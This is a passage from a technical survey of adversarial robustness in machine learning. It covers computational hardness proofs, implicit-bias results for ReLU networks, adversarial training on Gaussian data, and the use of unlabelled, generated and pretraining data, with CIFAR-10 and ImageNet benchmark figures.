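The sample counts so far are for a learner with unlimited computing time. With a realistic amount of time, a learner may fail to find a robust classifier even if one exists and there are enough examples to identify it. The failure may affect every fast algorithm or only the usual training method. Proofs of computational hardness cover broad groups of algorithms but use specially designed data, whereas the results on training cover only one method but use fairly ordinary Gaussian clusters.

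### Learning from averages alone

Bubeck and colleagues prove that, for a broad range of tasks, the number of examples isn't the main obstacle to robust learning. Suppose a learner has a finite list of classifiers and knows that one of them is robust. If it picks the classifier with the lowest robust error on its examples, the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The hard Gaussian tasks of Schmidt and colleagues reduce to about 2^d possible distributions, so on the order of d examples are enough. But nobody can check 2^d classifiers one by one when d is large, since for d = 10,000 this number has more than 3,000 digits.

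Proving that no fast algorithm can solve a task almost always requires an unproven assumption. Bubeck and colleagues instead restrict the algorithm's access to the data. In the statistical query model, the algorithm receives averages rather than individual examples. It chooses a function h with values between 0 and 1 and receives the average of h over each class, accurate to within some precision τ. A learner with real data can simulate T such queries using about T/τ² examples.

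Most standard learning methods fit this model. Each step of gradient descent, for instance, needs only the average gradient of the loss. The mean classifier needs only one average per coordinate, so the basic Gaussian model poses no computational problem.

### A robust classifier hidden in Gaussian noise

The hard task starts with two distributions on a line that share many moments, which are the averages of x, x², x³ and so on. In the simplest case, one distribution puts probability 1/2 on each of −1 and 1. The other puts 2/3 on 0 and 1/6 on each of −√3 and √3. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard normal distribution, but their fourth moments differ. They have no point in common, so anyone who knows where the points are can tell them apart perfectly.

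Bubeck and colleagues use larger versions of this pair, with m points for one class and m + 1 for the other. Both distributions match at least the first m moments of a standard normal distribution. Adding a little Gaussian noise to every point then turns each distribution into a mixture of narrow Gaussians, with gaps of order 1/√m between the two.

The construction uses k secret directions in d dimensions. Along each secret direction, one class follows the first distribution and the other class follows the second. In all other directions, both classes are standard Gaussian. Each class is therefore a Gaussian mixture, one with m^k components and the other with (m + 1)^k. For example, with m = 2 and k = 2, one class forms a 2×2 grid of clusters in the plane of the two secret directions, and the other forms a 3×3 grid.

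A classifier that knows the secret directions can separate the classes by a distance of order √(k/m). An algorithm that doesn't know them learns little from each query, because any one query reveals a difference between the classes for only a tiny share of the possible choices of directions. The number of nearly perpendicular choices is exponential in a power of d, so the algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise, far more so than any realistic number of examples would allow.

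The task so far is hard even without an attacker. Bubeck and colleagues make it easy on clean data by adding a coordinate that equals 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. Simple methods then quickly find a linear classifier that predicts the label from this coordinate. An attacker with a radius above ρ can erase the difference, so the learner again faces the original hard problem. With unlimited computing time, order d examples would still be enough to find a robust classifier.

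That classifier withstands only fairly small attacks. The hardness proof works only if m log d is larger than k log m by a constant factor, which limits √(k/m) to roughly √(log d). At d = 10,000, √(ln d) is about 3, while a typical input has length about 100.

Nearest-neighbour classification and some other methods fall outside the statistical query model, but Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for them too. In 2018, the only problems known to be exponentially hard for statistical queries but easy for other algorithms involved linear equations over finite fields.

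### Cryptographic versions

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, replace the restriction on algorithms with a cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Suppose one class consists of random 1,000-bit strings and the other of 1,000-bit strings generated from 500-bit seeds. There are at most 2^500 generated strings, so fewer than one random string in two billion lies within 100 bit flips of any of them. A classifier that checks whether its input is within 50 flips of a generated string is therefore almost always right, even if an attacker flips 50 bits. But no fast algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing, even without an attacker.

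They use a generator with a trapdoor, based on the product of two large primes, to obtain a robust classifier that is fast to run but hard to learn. Anyone who knows the primes can quickly recognise the generator's output, but no one else can if quadratic residuosity, a standard problem in number theory, is hard. An extra coordinate containing the label again makes the task easy on clean data.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) points out a gap in this argument. The primes help to recognise an exact output of the generator, but nobody knows how to use them to recognise an output with many flipped bits. A classifier can try every possible set of flips, but a 1,000-bit string has about 167 million candidates for up to three flips and more than 10²³ for ten. The fast classifier therefore tolerates only a small,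 fixed number of flips, not the constant share of the string that the original paper claims.

Degwekar and colleagues close the gap with an error-correcting code, which stores a message redundantly so that a decoder can recover it after some bits have changed. The message is a random string x plus one more bit. This bit is F(x) in one class and the opposite value in the other, where F is a function that looks random to anyone without its secret key. They put a bit that reveals the label in front of the encoded message.

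On clean data, a classifier only has to read the first bit. If an attacker erases that bit, a classifier with the key can still decode the message and check the last bit, even after the attacker has flipped an eighth of the string. A learner without the key would have to predict F on new strings, and no fast algorithm can do that better than chance. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography depends on the existence of these one-way functions.

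Another of their tasks uses a linear code, which is a set of strings defined by linear equations. One class consists of strings from the code, and the other of the same strings with every bit flipped. From clean examples, a fast learner can work out the equations and use them to classify new examples and even to produce them. But once an attacker flips a small share of the bits at random, no fast algorithm without a trapdoor can tell the classes apart, provided that a standard problem called learning parity with noise is hard. Degwekar and colleagues also construct tasks for which robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to run, so no learning algorithm can help.

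Most of these tasks are artificial because they add a fragile shortcut to a problem that is hard even without an attacker, and the attacker only removes the shortcut. The weak features of Tsipras and colleagues are a similar shortcut, but the robust feature in their task is easy to find. The task with the linear code has no added shortcut. The attacker's bit flips make it hard, and Degwekar and colleagues consider it more natural. The proofs show that robust learning can be exponentially slower than ordinary learning, but they do not show that this happens with photographs. Bubeck and colleagues called hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis.

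### A polynomial-time learner for Gaussian inputs

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, prove a positive result for inputs drawn from a single standard Gaussian, with labels that may follow any rule. They compare the learner with the best classifier that has a simple boundary, meaning that for every r, at most a fraction Kr of the inputs lies within ℓ2 distance r of the boundary. For a flat boundary through the centre, K is about 0.8.

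Their algorithm has a standard error at most η above that of the best such classifier, and only a share of order Kε of the inputs lies within ε of its own boundary. When Kε is at most of order η, it runs in time

d^(K²/η²)

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches the lower bound for statistical query algorithms that ignore robustness altogether, so here robustness adds little to the cost of computation.

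The main difficulty was checking robustness quickly. The algorithm classifies with a polynomial, and finding the largest value of a polynomial within a ball is NP-hard in general. Lange and colleagues therefore add a variable a for distance, and look for a polynomial Q(x, a) that increases with a at least as fast as it can change with x. Then, for every x′ within distance a of x, Q(x′, 0) is at most Q(x, a) and at least Q(x, −a). If these two bounds are close, no perturbation of size up to a changes the output much. The algorithm enforces the growth condition on Q only on average, and smooths the polynomial to make up for the exceptions.

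The running time is polynomial in d if K and η are fixed, but it isn't practical. For a flat boundary and η = 10%, K²/η² is already about 64. For general convex regions, K can grow as d^(1/4), which makes the running time exponential. The theorem doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the hidden grids of Bubeck and colleagues only resemble a standard Gaussian.

### Gradient training on clustered data

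Many networks can fit the same training data perfectly, and gradient descent tends to find some of them rather than others even when the loss doesn't distinguish between them. This tendency is the implicit bias of the training method. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove that it can lead to accurate but fragile networks. Their data form K round Gaussian clusters, each with its own label, whose means have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. The network has two layers and uses the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They train it without adversarial examples, using gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

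The proof relies on an earlier result about the end of training, so it doesn't need to follow the weights throughout. Once the training loss falls below 1/n, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges. The limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct label. Frei and colleagues show that every network satisfying these conditions is accurate on new data if n is at least of order K, up to logarithms. But a perturbation much smaller than √d can change its predictions. The perturbation depends only on the data distribution, so it works on different inputs and different trained networks. Some other two-layer ReLU networks would withstand perturbations of order √d. The theorem holds for networks of any width, so using a wider network doesn't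 avoid the problem.

Min and Vidal (2024) explain the fragility and propose a remedy in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*. In their account, the neurons of an ordinary ReLU network learn only the average direction of each class, even though each class contains many clusters. Suppose the data has 50 positive and 50 negative clusters with perpendicular means, scaled so that each mean has length 1. The resulting classifier sums the input's components along the positive means and, separately, along the negative means. It then replaces any sum below zero with zero and compares the two results.

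An input at the centre of a positive cluster has a positive sum of 1 and a negative sum of 0. An attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 can change each of the 100 components by 0.01. This lowers the positive sum by 0.5 and raises the negative sum by 0.5, making them equal. In general, making the sums equal takes a radius of 1/√K.

Min and Vidal change the activation so that a neuron with weights w responds to x with ReLU(w·x)^p/‖w‖₂^(p−1). With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU, while a larger p weakens the response to inputs that point in a different direction from w. Suppose p = 3 and each neuron has learned the mean of one cluster. The attack above then lowers the correct response only from 1 to 0.97, and the 50 wrong responses add up to 0.00005. The attacker does better by changing only two components, lowering the correct one to 0.5 and raising a wrong one to 0.5, which takes a radius of √2/2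 (about 0.71). With so little noise, no classifier can withstand a larger radius, because an attacker with radius √2/2 can already move a positive and a negative cluster to the same midpoint.

A short calculation suggests why training would produce different neurons in the two cases. A unit vector in the average direction of 50 perpendicular means has a component of 1/√50 along each of them. For p = 1, a neuron with this weight vector has a total response of about 7.1 to the 50 cluster centres, compared with 1 for a neuron aligned with a single mean. For p = 3, the totals are about 0.14 and 1, and for p = 2 they are both 1.

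The table compares the two papers after scaling the data of Min and Vidal so that their means also have length √d.

| | Frei and colleagues | Min and Vidal |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster means | Nearly perpendicular | Exactly perpendicular |
| Noise condition | σ ≤ 1 and K(c + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10, where c is the largest absolute product of two means | d/σ² much larger than K² log K |
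| Network | Two-layer ReLU with bias terms | Two-layer, ReLU raised to the power p, no bias terms |
| Radius that breaks the fragile classifier | Much smaller than √d | About √(d/K) |
| Radius the robust classifier withstands | Order √d | About √(d/2), for p ≥ 2 |
| Does training find the fragile classifier? | Proved, once the training loss is below 1/n | Conjectured for p = 1 |
| Does training find the robust classifier? | No | Conjectured for p from 3 up to some limit |

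Min and Vidal prove these radii for classifiers they construct explicitly. They offer a partial analysis and experiments in support of the conjecture about training. The conjecture requires little noise, many examples, a wide network and very small initial weights. They also report that the new activation makes shallow networks much more robust on real datasets. If p is too large, the neurons respond to almost nothing and training stalls.

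Frei and colleagues also assume very little noise at moderate dimensions. With d = 10,000 and 100 perpendicular clusters, σ must be below about 0.0024. With σ = 1, d must be at least about 1.4 million, even for two clusters. Neither result covers the basic Gaussian model, in which the means μ and −μ point in opposite directions.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* proves that small perturbations can change the predictions of untrained networks with random weights, so training isn't the only source of fragility. The length of the perturbation relative to the input is at most of order 1/√c, up to logarithmic factors, where c is the number of channels per position. This result can't explain why a trained network stays fragile, because an untrained network's predictions are unrelated to the labels.

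### Adversarial training on Gaussian data

For a linear classifier in the Gaussian model, minimizing the expected adversarial training loss also minimizes the robust error. Among weight vectors of the same ℓ2 length, the score under attack has the same noise and differs only in its mean. A higher mean therefore lowers both the robust error and the expected value of any loss that decreases with the score.

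With unlimited data and a radius below ‖μ‖, adversarial training finds the most robust classifier. When the radius is above ‖μ‖, the best choice is w = 0, so the classifier ignores its input. If the loss is also convex, like the logistic loss, the whole training objective is convex, and gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

With a finite sample, more data can make the resulting classifier worse on clean inputs. Min, Chen and Karbasi described three regimes in 2020 for Gaussian data and a linear loss, the negative of the score. With a weak attacker, more data always lowers the loss on clean inputs. With a medium attacker, that loss falls, rises and falls again as the sample grows. With a strong attacker, more data soon raises it.

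A direct calculation shows how such patterns can arise. When every weight is limited to between −1 and 1, adversarial training with the linear loss sets the weights using z̄, the average of the products yᵢxᵢ. A coordinate gets a weight of 1 if its average in z̄ is above ε, −1 if it is below −ε, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the expected score on a clean input for d = 10,000 and σ = 5. The outer columns use the running example. In the middle column, half of the coordinates have mean 1.02 and half have mean 0.8.

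| n | All means 1, ε = 0.5 | Means 1.02 and 0.8, ε = 1 | All means 1, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1,300 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 4,500 | 3,400 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 8,400 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,200 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,300 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 4,600 | 0 |

In the last column, the attacker can erase every coordinate. A weight is nonzero only because noise has pushed the average past 1.5, and more data removes this noise. The standard error is negligible after ten examples, but after 1,000 only about eight nonzero weights remain and the error is roughly 29%. In the middle column, the learner first drops the coordinates with mean 0.8 and only much later has enough data to establish that the other means exceed 1. The standard error stays negligible throughout, so the score dips but the classifier's accuracy hardly changes.

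The harm in the last column comes from training for robustness that is impossible at ε = 1.5. No classifier does better than chance under attack at that radius, so a learner that gives up clean accuracy gains no robustness. Training with a smaller radius would avoid the loss of accuracy.

### Exact learning curves

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies adversarial training by stochastic gradient descent on a mixture of two Gaussians that may differ in mean and covariance. The algorithm uses each example once, and the number of steps is proportional to the dimension d. As d grows, the adversarial loss throughout training, not only at the end, approaches a fixed curve that can be calculated from a system of differential equations. The result covers logistic regression and least squares, among other models.

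Sabelli's more detailed findings are for least squares with inputs from a single Gaussian and no label noise. If r is the prediction error on an input, an ℓ2 attacker can increase its size to |r| + ε‖w‖₂. Averaging half the square of this quantity and differentiating gives

- the ordinary gradient, multiplied by 1 + 0.8ε‖w‖₂/s
- a pull of the weights towards zero, with strength ε² + 0.8εs/‖w‖₂

where s is the root-mean-square value of r. Adversarial training therefore resembles ordinary training with a learning rate and a weight penalty that change along the way, and Sabelli proves a version of this for stochastic gradient descent. If training settles down, the final weights solve an ordinary least-squares problem with a fixed penalty on ‖w‖₂².

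The attacker also makes the learning rate harder to choose. In ordinary least squares without label noise, the errors vanish at the solution, so the steps shrink. Under attack, errors remain and the random steps keep disturbing the weights. Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the most robust weights.

Vilucchio and colleagues calculate the result of robust training when n, d and the number of features grow in proportion, and the classifier receives only transformed versions of the variables that determine the label. When the number of features is moderate, adding more can improve overall robustness while making some inputs more vulnerable to attacks that preserve the evidence for the label. These trends can reverse when the number of features becomes extremely large. The analysis also supports penalizing the dual norm ‖w‖∗ during training.

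### Which failures a better algorithm could remove

The ReLU networks of Frei and colleagues are fragile only because of the training method. With 100 perpendicular clusters, d = 10,000 and σ = 0.1, a training set needs about 520 random examples on average to include every cluster. Two inputs from the same cluster are about 14 apart, and two from different clusters are about 142 apart. Once the training set includes every cluster, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, therefore withstands ℓ2 perturbations of up to about 70. The limit for any classifier is about 71, while the average-direction classifier fails at about 10. The nearest-neighbour classifier is also fast and needs no adversarial training.

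Only a learner that already has the secret key can solve the cryptographic tasks quickly, unless the assumptions behind them are false. No method based on statistical queries, including gradient descent on any network, can solve the hidden-grid task, but another kind of algorithm might. Better algorithms can't help a learner that has too few examples to locate μ, or one that faces an attacker strong enough to make the classes coincide.

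Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to think that natural data are not of the cryptographic kind. They prove that any task with a fast robust classifier that no fast algorithm can learn would yield a one-way function and, under further conditions, a form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if classifying images produced new cryptography, so they suspect that natural tasks have fast learning algorithms that researchers haven't found yet. Their proof assumes a strong form of hardness, in which a single fast attacker defeats every efficiently learned classifier. Natural tasks could still be hard in a weaker sense, with a different attack for each classifier or with attacks that take a long time to find.

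## Whether unlabelled and generated data can meet the cost

Robust learning in the Gaussian model can take about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, but almost none of the extra examples need labels. A label only identifies which of the two Gaussians an input came from, and a classifier trained on a single labelled example can often label the rest correctly. This matters in practice because unlabelled images are much cheaper to collect than labelled ones.

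### Self-training in the Gaussian model

Self-training first builds the mean classifier from the few labelled examples. This rough classifier assigns a label, called a pseudo-label, to every unlabelled input. The learner then multiplies each unlabelled input by its pseudo-label and averages the results to get new weights.

In the running example, a classifier learned from one labelled example mislabels 0.004% of clean inputs, but an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.5 can fool it on almost all of them. If the classifier labels ten more inputs, all ten pseudo-labels are correct more than 99.9% of the time. In that case, averaging gives the same weights as ten labelled examples would, and the robust error falls below 1%.

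The method also works when many pseudo-labels are wrong. Suppose σ is 10 instead of 5, so that a classifier learned from one example mislabels about 16% of clean inputs. Each wrong pseudo-label cancels the signal from a correct one, so the average signal shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.16, or 68% of its full size. The noise stays the same, so the learner needs about 1/0.68², or 2.2, times as many inputs as it would with correct labels. By direct calculation, a robust error of 1% at ε = 0.5 takes one labelled example and about 150 unlabelled inputs, compared with 70 labelled examples.

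Training on pseudo-labels reinforces the rough classifier's mistakes only slightly here, because a pseudo-label depends on an input's noise only through the component along that classifier's weights. In the other 9,999 directions, the noise is independent of the pseudo-label and averages out as usual. The reinforced component adds noise of only about 0.05 to each weight, compared with a signal of 0.68.

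Three groups independently proved versions of this result in 2019. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues) both analyse self-training. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues) analyses a slightly different method. All three theorems assume ‖μ‖₂ = √d and an ℓ∞ attacker.

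| | Labelled examples | Unlabelled inputs | Noise level | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | n₀ | 288ε²√(n₀d) | σ = (n₀d)^(1/4) | at most 0.1% on average |
| Uesato and colleagues | 1 | order ε²√d | σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32 | at most 1% with high probability |
| Zhai and colleagues | 1 | order d | σ at most order d^(1/4) | at most 1% with high probability, for ε ≤ 1/2 |

Here n₀ is a number of labelled examples that brings the standard error to 1/3 or less. Carmon and colleagues' theorem holds once ε²√(d/n₀) exceeds an unspecified constant. In the example with σ = 10, n₀ is 1. For an error of 0.1%, their formula gives 7,200 unlabelled inputs, while direct calculation gives about 240. Much of the difference arises because the proof allows up to 5/12 of the pseudo-labels to be wrong, which would shrink the signal to a sixth and multiply the number of inputs by 36. Uesato and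 colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the running example, since it requires σ to be at most 0.31 when d = 10,000.

Zhai and colleagues use the unlabelled inputs without pseudo-labels, by finding the direction in which the inputs vary most. This direction is close to the line through μ and −μ. They then use the labelled example to determine which end of the line is class +1. Unlabelled data can't determine this, because swapping the two classes leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. By direct calculation, ten unlabelled inputs are also enough for this method to reach 1% robust error in the running example, so the method doesn't seem to need the order d unlabelled inputs used in the proof.

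Unlabelled inputs don't reduce the total amount of data a learner needs. A learner can always ignore labels, so an unlabelled input is never more useful than a labelled one, and the √d lower bound still applies to the combined number of labelled and unlabelled inputs.

The unlabelled inputs also have to be relevant. Carmon and colleagues study a case where only a share α of them comes from the two clouds and the rest is noise centred at zero. The irrelevant inputs add noise but no signal, so self-training needs 1/α² times as many inputs in total, or 1/α times as many relevant ones. If a tenth of the inputs are relevant in the running example, 1,000 of them are about as useful as ten fully relevant ones. Carmon and colleagues also prove that, for self-training, this dependence on α can't be improved in general.

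### Why the idea might carry over to images

An attack succeeds only if the classifier was already wrong about the clean input or if some allowed perturbation changes its answer. The robust error is therefore at most the standard error plus the probability that an allowed perturbation can change the answer. Measuring that probability doesn't require labels. Zhai and colleagues use this split to derive a bound that applies to any data distribution but doesn't give the number of unlabelled inputs needed.

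For images, the second part, instability, was by far the larger. Uesato and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network from 2018 that classified 87% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 46% under attack. Its standard error was therefore 13%, and at least another 41% of the images were vulnerable only because its answers were unstable.

### Experiments with more images in 2018 and 2019

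Schmidt and colleagues tested whether robustness requires more training data on three small-image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). They trained networks on random subsets of increasing size and recorded the best accuracy at each size against ℓ∞ attacks of several radii. Reaching any given accuracy took considerably more images with an attacker than without one. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

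On CIFAR-10, their network resisted attacks on nearly all of its training images but on only 47% of new ones, while its standard accuracy was 87%. The 47% was the best published robust accuracy in 2018, and the best networks now exceed 70%. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

Carmon and colleagues tested this by adding 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10. They used a classifier to select images resembling the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They generated pseudo-labels with an ordinary network that had 96% standard accuracy, then trained a second network for robustness on all the images. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, where 255 is the full range of a pixel value, robust accuracy rose from 55.4% for the best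 earlier method to 62.5%, and standard accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Self-training without the robust loss gave 96.4% standard accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, so the extra images improved robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

SVHN allowed a cleaner test of whether labels matter, because its 531,000 extra images have labels that the researchers could remove. At radius 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with them unlabelled and 86.4% with their true labels, so the labels added less than half a percentage point.

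Uesato and colleagues found that pseudo-labels are useful even when nearly half of them are wrong. Networks trained with such labels still had a robust accuracy 6 to 8 percentage points higher than networks trained only on the labelled images. Uesato and colleagues explain this by the split above, since an image with the wrong label still helps to make the network's answers stable.

The relevance of the images mattered more. Adding 200,000 web images to CIFAR-10 slightly raised robust accuracy under the strongest attack in their study, but adding 500,000 lowered it from 52.6% to 49.0%. They attribute the drop to the larger share of images that don't resemble CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues got a large gain from 500,000 images, perhaps partly because their classifier had an eleventh class for images outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

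### Data or network size?

Larger training sets usually go together with larger networks, so it is hard to tell which one caused an improvement. The results of Uesato and colleagues partly separate the two effects, because they first added 200,000 unlabelled images while keeping a 34-layer network, and then increased the depth to 106 layers with the same images. The table shows the change in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, in percentage points.

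| Change | Weaker attack (20 gradient steps) | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 more images, 34 layers | +5.1 | +0.8 |
| 106 layers instead of 34, same images | +1.5 | +3.0 |

Most of the improvement appears to come from the data when measured with the weaker attack, but from the network's depth when measured with the stronger one. The weaker attack misses some harmful perturbations, so the second column is more reliable. The two causes also interact, since the researchers tried deeper networks because the 34-layer one could no longer fit the enlarged training set.

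*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested published networks on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Three networks from one family, with 26, 46 and 104 million parameters, had robust accuracies of 43.1%, 47.0% and 49.6%. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points as size quadrupled. Two networks of another type, both with 88 million parameters but trained by different groups, scored 38.8% and 53.1%, so differences in training can matter more than a fourfold difference in size.

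### Generated images and current accuracy

Researchers later replaced the web images with generated ones. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained generative models on the CIFAR-10 training set alone, added the generated images to the training data, and reached 66.1% robust accuracy at radius 8/255. Wang and colleagues (2023) used a better generator and 50 million generated images. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists their network at 70.7% on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, and calls it the state of the art.

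That description is out of date. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the same network fifth on CIFAR-10. The top network, by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), reaches about 74%. It has 94 layers and Wang's has 70, so the difference of about three points can't be attributed to data alone.

For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports AutoAttack accuracies between 26% and 64% at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, with standard accuracies between 50% and 84%. Higher ImageNet robust accuracies may exist, because the paper's highest CIFAR-10 figure, also 64%, is well below Wang's result. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 figures aren't directly comparable, since the ImageNet attacks use half the radius but the classifier must choose among 1,000 classes instead of ten.

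### Whether generated data adds information

In the Gaussian model, the lower bound that Schmidt and colleagues proved on the number of examples still applies when a learner trains on generated data. A generator trained on n examples is a randomised function of those examples, so a learner that trains on its output is itself a randomised learning algorithm with n examples. The bound holds for all such algorithms.

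Suppose a learner in the running example has four labelled examples. It fits a Gaussian to each class, centred at plus or minus the average of the four signed examples, and draws a million new examples from the fit. The average of the new signed examples is almost exactly the original average, so the robust error at ε = 0.5 stays at about 71%.

But the lower bound limits the best possible learner, and most learners do worse. Generated data can contain information that is built into the generator but missing from the learner. Suppose a generator is built on the correct assumption that all 10,000 coordinate means are equal. It can then estimate their common value to within about 0.05 from a single labelled example. A mean classifier trained on 100 examples from this generator has a robust error far below one in a billion, while the same classifier trained on the one real example fails on nearly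 every input. The improvement comes entirely from the assumption, and if it were wrong, the generated data would mislead the classifier.

Image generators also have built-in assumptions, such as how nearby pixels relate to each other, and some of these may improve robustness. Generated images may also prevent memorisation, since a network that has fitted its 50,000 training images almost perfectly under attack has little left to learn from them. Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic images drawn from a Gaussian distribution can improve robustness, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from training the network to give stable answers at more points, whatever the images show.

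Gowal's and Wang's groups trained their networks using no real images beyond the 50,000 that Schmidt and colleagues had in 2018, yet robust accuracy rose from 47% to over 70%. Those 50,000 images therefore contained enough information for at least this much robustness, given suitable assumptions and enough computing power. A shortage of real images can't by itself explain the low accuracy of 2018, though it could still limit further gains. The objection also doesn't apply to a generator trained on a larger collection, because that collection brings in outside information, but its images should then count towards the number of examples.

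### Pretraining on other tasks

A learner might also get its assumptions from related tasks. Kumano studies in-context learning, in which a transformer trains on many Gaussian tasks and then gets n clean examples of a new one in its prompt. Within each task, both classes have the same covariance. Across tasks, the mean and covariance differ only by a random rotation, which the transformer must infer from the prompt. The ℓ2 attacker again perturbs only the input to be classified, with a radius below ‖μ‖₂.

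Before the rotation, the most robust weights for such a task are

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where τ is 0 without an attacker and grows with ε. Standard pretraining teaches the transformer to compute the weights for τ = 0. Adversarial pretraining, which perturbs the test input of every training task, teaches it to use the right value of τ.

Kumano proves that after adversarial pretraining on T tasks, the robust error on any new task of this kind exceeds the robust Bayes error by at most a constant times

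1/√T + 1/n

with high probability. The constant can depend on the dimension. The transformer is linear, and the theorem assumes that it has at least r layers, where r is the number of different noise levels among the directions in which μ has a component. The construction in the proof uses each further layer to multiply by the covariance once more. With r layers, the transformer can combine μ, Σμ and so on up to Σ^(r−1)μ, which is enough to produce the most robust weights.

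After standard pretraining, by contrast, the excess robust error stays at a fixed positive value if r is at least 2, even with unlimited tasks and examples. In the earlier example with μ = (1, 1) and noise standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, τ is about 0.32 at ε = 1. A transformer with standard pretraining would approach a robust error of 46% on every rotated copy of this task, while one with adversarial pretraining would approach the minimum of 20.8%.

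If the noise is the same in every direction, r is 1 and the two kinds of pretraining lead to the same predictions. Adversarial pretraining then has no advantage in the limit against an ℓ2 attacker. It also does not remove the need for order √d examples in the prompt near the threshold radius, since the transformer still has to estimate the new mean.

The theorem about adversarial pretraining assumes that training finds the best parameters. Kumano proves that gradient training finds them only for two layers and r of at most 2, with most of the parameters held fixed. In a simulation with 100 dimensions and r = 10, a ten-layer transformer came very close to the robust Bayes error after adversarial pretraining on 40,000 tasks, with 100,000 examples in each prompt. After standard pretraining, the same architecture remained far from that error. Even a two-layer transformer came close with adversarial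 pretraining, so r layers are sufficient but not always necessary.

The results on photographs are weaker. Kumano trained standard non-linear transformers with six layers on tasks with two classes of images, then tested them on new classes.

| Images | Pretraining | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
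| Caltech-256 | Standard | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

Adversarial pretraining roughly doubled robust accuracy or better, but it lowered standard accuracy. With two equally common classes, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the result for Tiny ImageNet is barely better than that. Real tasks also differ by more than a rotation, and the theorems don't cover tasks with different means or covariances.

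## Whether image datasets have an intrinsic robustness limit

The best networks still fail under attack on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images. Some of these failures might be unavoidable, like the errors in the Gaussian model when an attacker can make the classes overlap. Since nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, researchers have tried to estimate the lowest possible robust error from the images in a dataset.

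### Matching images of opposite classes

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the matching method from the earlier six-number example to images. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and calculated the distance between every image in one class and every image in the other. Two images from different classes conflict if they are at most 2ε apart. A standard assignment algorithm then found the largest set of conflicting pairs in which no image appears twice. If there were 500 such pairs among the 4,000 images, every classifier's robust error would be at least 12.5%.

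They used classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For comparison, they adversarially trained a small convolutional network on the first two datasets and a larger one on CIFAR-10, then attacked the networks on the same images. The gap between the networks' errors and the bound widened as ε grew, most on CIFAR-10. Training no longer converged beyond a certain ℓ2 radius.

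| Dataset | Classes | Standard accuracy | Radius where training stopped converging | Root-mean-square change per value, on a 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits 3 and 7 | 99.9% | 3.8 | 35 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dresses and sneakers | 99.9% | 4.8 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cats and horses | 97% | 1.5 | 7 |

Training failed at the smallest radius on CIFAR-10, although the bound for CIFAR-10 needed the largest radius to reach chance level. Bhagoji and colleagues infer from the bound that CIFAR-10's classes are better separated than those of the other two datasets. Image size explains part of the difference in the bounds, since a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values as an MNIST image, so the same change per value has about twice the ℓ2 length. The gap between the trained model's error and the bound can't come from a failure to generalise, because the error was measured on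 training images. The gap could be wider than measured, since a stronger attack might find more errors.

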